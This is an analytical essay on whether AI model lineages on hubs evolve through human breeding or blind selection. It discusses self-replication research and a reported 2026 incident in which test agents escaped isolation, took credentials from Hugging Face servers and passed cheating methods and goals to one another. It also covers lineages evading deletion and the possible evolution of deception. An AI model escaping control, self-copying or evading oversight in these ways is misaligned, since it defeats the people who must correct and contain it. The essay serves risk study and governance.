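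An agent can consider reasons, but it may share faults with the models it judges. Suppose agents built on one model family tend to rate that family's writing style highly. They would then pick its members as parents more often, and the derivatives would inherit both the style and the preference for it. As more agents ran on these derivatives, the family's advantage would grow without anyone having asked for it. A person could still end this by giving the agents a better test. A study could look for the effect by having agents from different families choose parents from the same list, with the models' names hidden.

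Most copying on hubs still seems to depend on people and scripts. The largest publisher of quantized uncensored models takes requests from the public. Another account has converted so many models of all kinds that it probably uses a script. The third degree is probably no longer rare, since agents now create many of the new repositories. However, the records show only what created a repository, not who chose its contents. Neither the lineage studies nor the counts of uncensored models describe a family of hub models that finds its own computers.

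### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves, shows what can evolve when no one chooses the parents. The ecologist Thomas Ray built it around 1990 and started it with an 80-instruction program he had written to copy itself. Instructions sometimes changed at random, and when memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest. Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours instead.

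The parasites in Tierra were scaffolded reproducers, like viruses. They could not copy themselves, but they multiplied because neighbouring programs could not block them. Resistant programs evolved later, through further random changes and selection. Boudry adds that Tierra also produced parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. Blind selection can therefore happen without self-copying. On a hub, the lack of self-copying prevents blind selection only to the extent that whoever copies the models can tell them apart and reject some.

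Tierra is weak evidence about how fast anything similar would happen with AI models. Its programs were tiny, so many generations could pass in a single run, whereas one copy of a mid-sized language model takes up several gigabytes and needs an expensive computer to run at a useful speed. Tierra was also a closed system, and Boudry points out that such worlds are open only in that people don't impose the selection pressures, since researchers keep the programs safely confined.

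In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites coding agents, software also does the copying, but Boudry counts the process as breeding because people set the tests. The tests are software bugs to fix (SWE-bench) and programming challenges (Polyglot). He repeats a suggestion from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that the machine is like a corn breeder, while Tierra is like a dish of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic.

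By the criterion of choice, Boudry's reading is correct. If the designers had rewarded short programs instead of working ones, agents that wrote short programs would have multiplied. But Müller and colleagues are right that the loop is unusual, because the tests reward coding skill, which the system also uses to improve itself. A corn plant with bigger kernels, by contrast, is no better at breeding corn. This overlap could make the process faster and harder to follow, but the process would become blind only if the tests no longer determined which agents have offspring.

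### From copying to a lineage

AI systems can already copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2025), who found that AI systems could do so without being explicitly told to, and Air and colleagues (2026), who found that language models could make unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In 2025, models had many but not all of the skills tested by RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests for the separate skills that self-copying requires. Models have become much more capable since then. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that self-copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it makes a move to uncontrolled evolution possible.

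A real break-in shows that agents can also take over computers that nobody gave them. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents took credentials and some private data, but neither OpenAI's account nor the main findings of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) report that any agent copied its own weights.

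Text did spread among the agents. According to METR, an AI evaluation group, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. One newly started agent received the research notes of the agent that had set up the board, then gave out hundreds of assignments. Methods for cheating, and even goals, passed from agent to agent while the weights stayed the same. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from others, although some refused to take part. The notes were the scaffolded reproducers here, and the agents could decline to copy them. Activity on the main board dropped sharply within a week, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

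A model that can copy itself does not necessarily form a lineage that persists, varies and undergoes selection. Many kinds of cell in the human body can copy themselves, and they mutate in the process. But Godfrey-Smith notes that an advantage one cell gains over another has little long-term effect unless the cell belongs to the germ line, which produces eggs and sperm. The other cells' descendants die with the body. A model that copies itself in a test is in a similar position if the testers delete everything afterwards.

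In rare cases a cell's descendants do outlive the body. Rainey describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread when tumour cells pass from one animal to another. These cells descend from ordinary body cells but now form separate populations that accumulate mutations and undergo natural selection. A lineage of AI models that escaped its developers' control would make a similar transition, to the feral state that both Boudry and his critics consider dangerous.

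A lineage persists only if each copy leaves, on average, at least one copy that survives. Suppose defenders delete 99% of a model's copies every week, and each survivor makes 50 new ones. The population halves each week (0.01 × 50 = 0.5), so 1,000 copies fall to about one in ten weeks. If the copies are all alike, the lineage then probably dies out. But suppose a change in one copy lets 4% of its descendants escape deletion each week. Their number doubles each week (0.04 × 50 = 2), reaching about 1,000 after ten weeks.

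In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues compare this danger to antibiotic resistance, because any control that is not completely effective selects for the ability to evade it. As with the weeds in rice paddies, people's own efforts at removal leave them with more of what they were trying to remove. Boudry accepts that a feral lineage would be very hard to stamp out. He expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades, including some that alter their own code. That record is reassuring about programs with a few built-in tricks, but less so about a lineage that could look for new weaknesses by itself.

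Obtaining an open-weight model's weights would be easy, because anyone can download them. Paying for the computers would be harder. If a copy costs $20 a day to run and earns $15 a day doing small jobs online, it will run out of money. If it earns $25, it can save $5 a day and pay for the first day of a second copy after four days.

If a lineage of models copied itself without anyone's permission but earned money from customers, the customers' tastes would still affect which traits spread, because copies that pleased them would earn more and multiply faster. If customers came to prefer models that refuse harmful requests, those models would gain an advantage. In a lineage that stole its computing time, the copies that best escaped notice would multiply, regardless of what anyone wanted from them.

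## Which observations would count as evidence, and how far they would reach

A model lineage that ran on stolen computing time would be easy to classify, because nobody would be choosing its members. A model hub's records are harder to interpret because the same observation often fits several explanations, so it helps to write down what each explanation predicts before looking at the data.

### What each hypothesis predicts

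Three hypotheses could explain why a trait such as a low refusal rate became more common. It may have spread by luck (neutral copying), because of what people wanted (human breeding), or through selection that did not depend on what people wanted (blind selection).

| Observation | Neutral copying | Human breeding | Blind selection | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily skewed popularity | Expected | Expected | Expected | **No** |
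| Family resemblance | Expected | Expected | Expected | **No** |
| Directed change | Possible, since makers can alter a trait they ignored when picking a parent | Likely, if makers want the change | Possible, since a trait that someone introduced can then spread by itself | **No** |
| A trait predicts adoption among matched siblings | No, apart from chance | Yes, in the direction people's wishes favour | Yes, whatever people want | Only rules out neutral copying |
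| A trait spreads though users do worse | Only by luck, so not repeatedly | Yes, if people like the trait or miss the harm | Yes, if the trait helps copying | Only rules out neutral copying, and only if it recurs |
| Persistence after people try to remove it | Models return regardless of the trait | Models return while people want them | Variants that are harder to remove gain ground even if nobody wants them | Yes, but only with good records |
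| Copying with no person involved | Possible, if a script copies at random | Possible, if software follows its owner's aims | Likely, but not required | **No**, unless the records show who set the aim |

Skewed popularity is the best documented of these observations and the least informative. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, mapped the recorded family links on Hugging Face in February 2026. The number of derivatives per model roughly followed a power law, with a few models having enormous numbers and most having hardly any. They attribute this to path dependence, meaning that early choices constrain later ones, but did not compare the distribution with what neutral copying would produce. Even a good fit would not have ruled out selection, because power laws can also arise when better parents attract more copies.

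The same study includes a measure that looks more revealing. It compares how many later makers build on a new model with how many go on building on its parent. For the 90 days after a model's release, X is the number of new models derived from it alone, Z the number derived from its parent alone, and Y the number derived from both. The index is

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

If three new models derive from the model alone, two from its parent alone and one from both, the index is 1/6, or about 0.17. A value of −1 means that all the new models derive from the parent alone. Wei and colleagues found an average of −0.53 across 29,286 models that had both a recorded parent and derivatives of their own, and most values were close to −1.

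Breeders would behave like this if the parent were usually the better model, but so would makers who copied blindly. If a parent already has 99 derivatives and its new fine-tune has one, a maker who imitates a random earlier choice has a 99% chance of picking the parent.

Family resemblance is equally ambiguous. Cebrian found that in 94.5% of the recorded fine-tuning links to a vision-language model, the parent was also a vision-language model. The share of text models' fine-tunes that gained vision peaked at 0.94% in November 2024 and was 0.02% the following April, although vision was becoming much more common in the major model families. This pattern fits vision spreading from a few founding models, but makers may have built on those early models because they wanted vision or because the models happened to attract attention first.

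Finding that a trait predicts adoption among matched siblings is more useful evidence, because it rules out neutral copying. To separate breeding from blind selection, researchers also need to see what happens when people's wishes change. They can't easily change the wishes of thousands of hobbyists, but they can change the instructions given to software agents. For example, they could give 400 agents the same list of models, telling 200 to pick parents that refuse harmful requests and 200 to pick parents that comply. If low refusal spread only in the group told to pick compliant parents, the instructions would be the cause. If it spread equally in both groups, the cause would be something else, perhaps the list's ranking or a bias that the agents share. The result would apply to agents' choices, and human makers might behave differently.

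### The same statistics as fruit flies

Some researchers look for evolution in the overall statistics of a population instead of tracing individual traits. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) covers designs published in research papers, not model files on a hub. It compiles 935 ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component of a neural network and measure how its performance changes, much as biologists disable a gene.

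Researchers had removed a whole component in 568 of the experiments. Performance fell in 68% of these, barely changed in 19% and improved in 13%. The distribution of effects was similar in shape to those reported for fruit flies and yeast, with more very large effects than a bell curve would produce. Spiro also found parallels with living things in the cumulative number of named architectures, which rose along an S-shaped curve, and in repeated invention. Different research groups had separately invented each of 14 features three to five times, much as eyes evolved more than once.

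None of this identifies who or what does the selecting. Spiro says human engineers direct the process and concludes that the statistical structure is "determined by fitness landscape topology rather than the mechanism of selection". If that is right, a population would show the same pattern under human breeding or natural selection, so finding the pattern wouldn't favor either explanation.

The pattern may not be specific to evolution. Spiro considers whether removing random parts from a Boeing 737 would give a similar distribution, and notes that deliberately damaging lines of software does give a skewed one with some very large effects. Spiro replies that modular design alone would not explain all three parallels. But S-shaped growth is common wherever something spreads through a network, and Laufer and colleagues found it in the ten largest model families on Hugging Face. Spiro also acknowledges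 that repeated invention is less striking among researchers who read one another's papers.

The biological data in the comparison are also thin. Measurements of individual mutations were available for only two of the eight organisms, so Spiro generated artificial samples for the other six from published summaries.

One result does seem to bear on human direction. Spiro found that 13% of removals improved performance, while only 3% to 5% of mutations were beneficial in the organisms compared, and treats the gap as a measure of how much directed search outperforms blind search. However, none of the 140 experiments that Spiro collected by hand were improvements, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted, so the 13% figure depends heavily on how the experiments were collected. Even a reliable figure would show only that engineers have some foresight about which changes to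 try, not who chooses among the results.

### Removals as natural experiments

Researchers could use model hubs to test the prediction by Müller and colleagues that imperfect control selects for evasion. When a hub removes a group of models on a known date, they can check which models reappear and whether those have changed.

The largest such removal involved Civitai, a hub for image-generating models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) recorded 231,252 models there by January 2025. Most were adapters, and about 15% of the adapters imitated particular people. That May, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people, which users had relied on to make pornography without the subjects' consent. It deleted at least 50,000 such models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* then reported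 that over 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face.

According to 404 Media, an organised group downloaded the deleted models and uploaded them again, some using a tool that handled whole batches. The uploaders gave the models generic names such as "Test model" and kept an index on a separate site. The reporter could trace the files because Wagner and Cetinic supplied a list of the deleted models with each file's hash, a code computed from its contents. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, so the re-uploaded models had the same weights as the originals.

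The generic names made the models harder to find, which looks like the evasion that Müller and colleagues predict. But the uploaders added the names on purpose, so this is directed change. A derivative also would not inherit the name, because it is part of the model's page and not its weights.

Other cases will be less clear, but comparing each returning model with its deleted original can distinguish between the possibilities. Suppose a hub removes 10,000 models, 1,000 of which have a feature that makes them hard to detect, and 1,000 of the removed models return within a year. If people restored models without regard to the feature, about 100 of the returning models should have it, but suppose 300 do.

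- If 200 of the 300 lacked the feature before the removal, someone added it. The other 100 are what indiscriminate restoration would produce, so there is no sign of selection.
- If all 300 had the feature before the removal, then 30% of the models with it returned, compared with about 8% of those without it. This would be selection for evasion.

Researchers would still have to find out why the evasive models did better. Re-uploaders may have picked models they expected to last, which is breeding. Or they may have restored models of every kind, and moderators may have caught the less evasive ones again, which is closer to crop mimicry. To show that the models spread because of their own properties and not because people wanted them, researchers would need to see the evasive variants multiply after the re-uploaders had lost interest. The 5,000 models from Civitai do not show this, since hundreds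 of people were still sharing them.

Hubs also copy from one another. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models on eight hubs whose makers advertised them for uses that hubs prohibit or restrict, mostly generating sexual content. Hubs themselves had mirrored 40.76% of these models across platforms. They may copy models without choosing each one, so a model can persist because of where its maker happened to publish it.

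About 12% of the models remained accessible after their original platform had banned them. This is not a survival rate, because the count could not include banned models that vanished completely. The search also relied on words in the models' descriptions and would have missed most of those called "Test model". Wang and colleagues also found a trait that works against copying. Some makers put sensitive words in a model's description so that anyone who re-uploads it to a stricter platform will run into that platform's moderation.

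A good experiment also needs similar models that nobody removed. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face took down some, but not all, of the models a journalist had reported to it, which may have created such a group by accident. The two groups would be comparable only if the company did not remove the worst or most popular models first. Delays in removal allow another comparison. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites reporting that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. If models that stayed up longer after the first request had more copies elsewhere, slow removal would explain their persistence more simply than any trait of the models.

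### Five properties of an evolvable system

Rana and Singh propose shifting attention from how capable a model is to the question "Can this system become a lineage?" They would have regulators check for five properties. On a hub, the results of this check differ between a stored file and an agent that runs on it.

| Property | A stored model file | An agent running on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself or starts new instances | No; people, scripts or agents copy it | Possible, if it can reach its weights or obtain computers |
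| Changes persist and pass to successors | Yes, through the weights | Yes, also through memories, instructions and tools |
| Something produces variants | Yes, such as fine-tuning and merging | Yes, and it may rewrite its own code |
| Something selects among variants | Yes, mainly makers' choices | Yes, possibly including customers or mere survival |
| Access to the outside world | No | Depends on its permissions |

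A file on a hub has three of the five properties, but an agent running the same weights could have all five. The other two depend on what the user connects the model to, so assessing the file alone would miss most of the risk.

Rana and Singh propose thresholds that are rules, not numerical limits. Under these rules, agents should not acquire cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers should run agents in isolation, have risky actions logged independently, and specify shutdown tests in advance. They should also sign each variant of an agent so they can revoke it. The signing rule would be hard to enforce for open-weight models, since a downloaded file can run without a valid signature.

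Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering adapters, merges, instructions, memories and tools. This would put into practice a proposal by Müller and colleagues to treat model variants as genetic material. Testing the three hypotheses would require hubs to keep some further records:

- **All parents.** Most models still have no recorded parent. A full record would also include the proportions used in a merge and any model that wrote the training data.
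- **Measured traits.** The hub would run the same tests of refusal and usefulness on a random sample of new models and their parents.
- **Who chose.** For each derivative, the record would show whether a person, a script or an agent picked the parent, and who set the aim.
- **The alternatives.** A model that makers saw and rejected is different from one they never saw. The hub could record which models appeared in a maker's search results and publish only totals, to protect privacy.
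- **Removed models.** The hash, parent, date and reason for removal would remain on record after the file had gone.
- **Changes to the hub itself.** When Hugging Face began recording creation dates in March 2022, it gave every older model the same date. Laufer and colleagues warn that this could make those models look more alike than they are.

Most of these records would be easy to keep. Measuring traits would take more work, since someone has to run each model, and uploaders might object to questions about their aims. A sample of a few thousand models would allow a first test, though people who volunteer such information may not be typical of model makers.

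### What a handful of generations can show

Most family trees on Hugging Face are wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune, but only 40,922 chains from grandparent to grandchild and 10,965 chains one generation longer. About 21% of fine-tunes with a recorded parent therefore have a recorded grandparent, and about 6% have a great-grandparent. The deepest chains in the wider data reach nearly 40 generations. One maker can produce a chain that long by repeatedly retraining their own latest version, possibly without anyone choosing between rival models along the way.

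Model lineages are deeper than the hub's records suggest. Wei and colleagues note that Qwen3 clearly continues Qwen2, yet the hub shows no link between them. Dalla Riva would count such a successor as a descendant if it inherited enough of the older model's design, data or training recipe. But companies develop these successors internally, so outsiders can't see which candidates lost.

Two generations are enough to measure a trait's heritability and its advantage in a single round of copying. More generations help to separate a steady trend from chance. Suppose selection lowers the average refusal rate by 1 point per generation, while chance typically moves it by 2 points in either direction. After four generations, selection has lowered the rate by 4 points, but chance has typically moved it by about 2 × √4 = 4 points, so the trend is hard to see. After 16 generations, the trend is easier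 to see because selection has lowered the rate by 16 points and chance has typically moved it by about 8.

Hubs have thousands of families, and studying many of them can partly make up for the lack of depth. Across 16 unrelated families, one generation of the same selection would lower the average by 1 point, with a typical error of 2 / √16 = 0.5. The effect would be as clear as after 16 generations in one family.

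Even a large number of model families can't show what selection builds up over many generations if each family is only a few generations deep. This limits tests of the increasing deception that Boudry expects from a Darwinian process. A hub study could test whether deceptiveness is heritable and gives an advantage, but it could rarely follow the trait for many generations. If it finds no highly evolved deception among models three generations from their base, that is therefore weak evidence that such deception can't evolve.

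Small advantages also take many generations to become visible. If 1% of models have a trait that derivatives always inherit and that brings 5% more derivatives per generation, its share after five generations is only about 1.3%, a change most studies would miss. If the advantage persists for 100 generations, the share reaches about 57%.

### From stored files to competing agents

Hendrycks's claim concerns agents that compete for work and influence in an economy. A model file stored on a hub does not act until someone runs it, so evidence from hubs can only partly test his claim.

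A trait passes the constant-value test if models with it are adopted more widely than equally useful models without it. If a large, careful study found no such trait, that would count against the view that variation, heredity and unequal reproduction are enough to make harmful traits spread, because hubs have all three. It would also support the idea that makers are fairly competent breeders. But hubs lack several things that matter in Hendrycks's argument.

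Agents could inherit traits outside the model weights. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its instructions, skills and memory while it works. Useful changes could pass to other agents without anyone uploading a model. They could also accumulate much faster than fine-tunes do, so an advantage too small to detect on a hub could matter among agents that went through 100 generations in a month.

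Model hubs also lack the competition between companies that Hendrycks describes. He expects managers to give agents more power because their rivals do, but a hobbyist choosing a model to fine-tune does not face that pressure. The most capable models are missing from hubs too, because the leading companies keep their weights private. A negative result from hubs would be weak evidence about which of those models businesses adopt, or about agents that obtain their own computers.

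If flattery, for example, repeatedly led people to make more derivatives of a model than of its equally useful siblings, and the flattering models' users got worse answers, a harmful trait would have spread through people's free choices, among models that have no desires. This would undermine the assumption that breeding keeps AI good for the people who breed it, and it would be an example in AI of selection favouring traits at people's expense.

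It would not show that the models were selfish agents, or that the harm would keep growing until the most influential systems were selfish. It would show blind selection only if the trait kept spreading after people had turned against it. The effect might also be larger or smaller for agents. An employer paying an agent to do a job may notice bad work sooner than a hobbyist would, or may miss it because the work is too complex to check.

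Hub evidence could also help predict which traits a feral lineage would start with. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs keep many traits of their domestic ancestors. An escaped lineage of AI models would likewise start with whatever traits people had bred or trained into it, including any they had overlooked.

The two sides disagree about how much a negative result should reassure us. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Since the possible harms include the collapse of society, they want regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm. He blames the precautionary principle for slowing nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil-fuel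 pollution, and for delaying a useful COVID-19 vaccine. He still allows for a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks.

Both camps already support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and no result from stored files would justify dropping it. Such results are more relevant to whether open-weight models need the central control over reproduction that Müller and colleagues recommend. If independent makers reliably weeded out harmful traits, the case for extending that control to ordinary fine-tunes would be weaker. If harmful traits spread despite the makers' efforts, a ban limited to self-replicating agents would not solve that problem.
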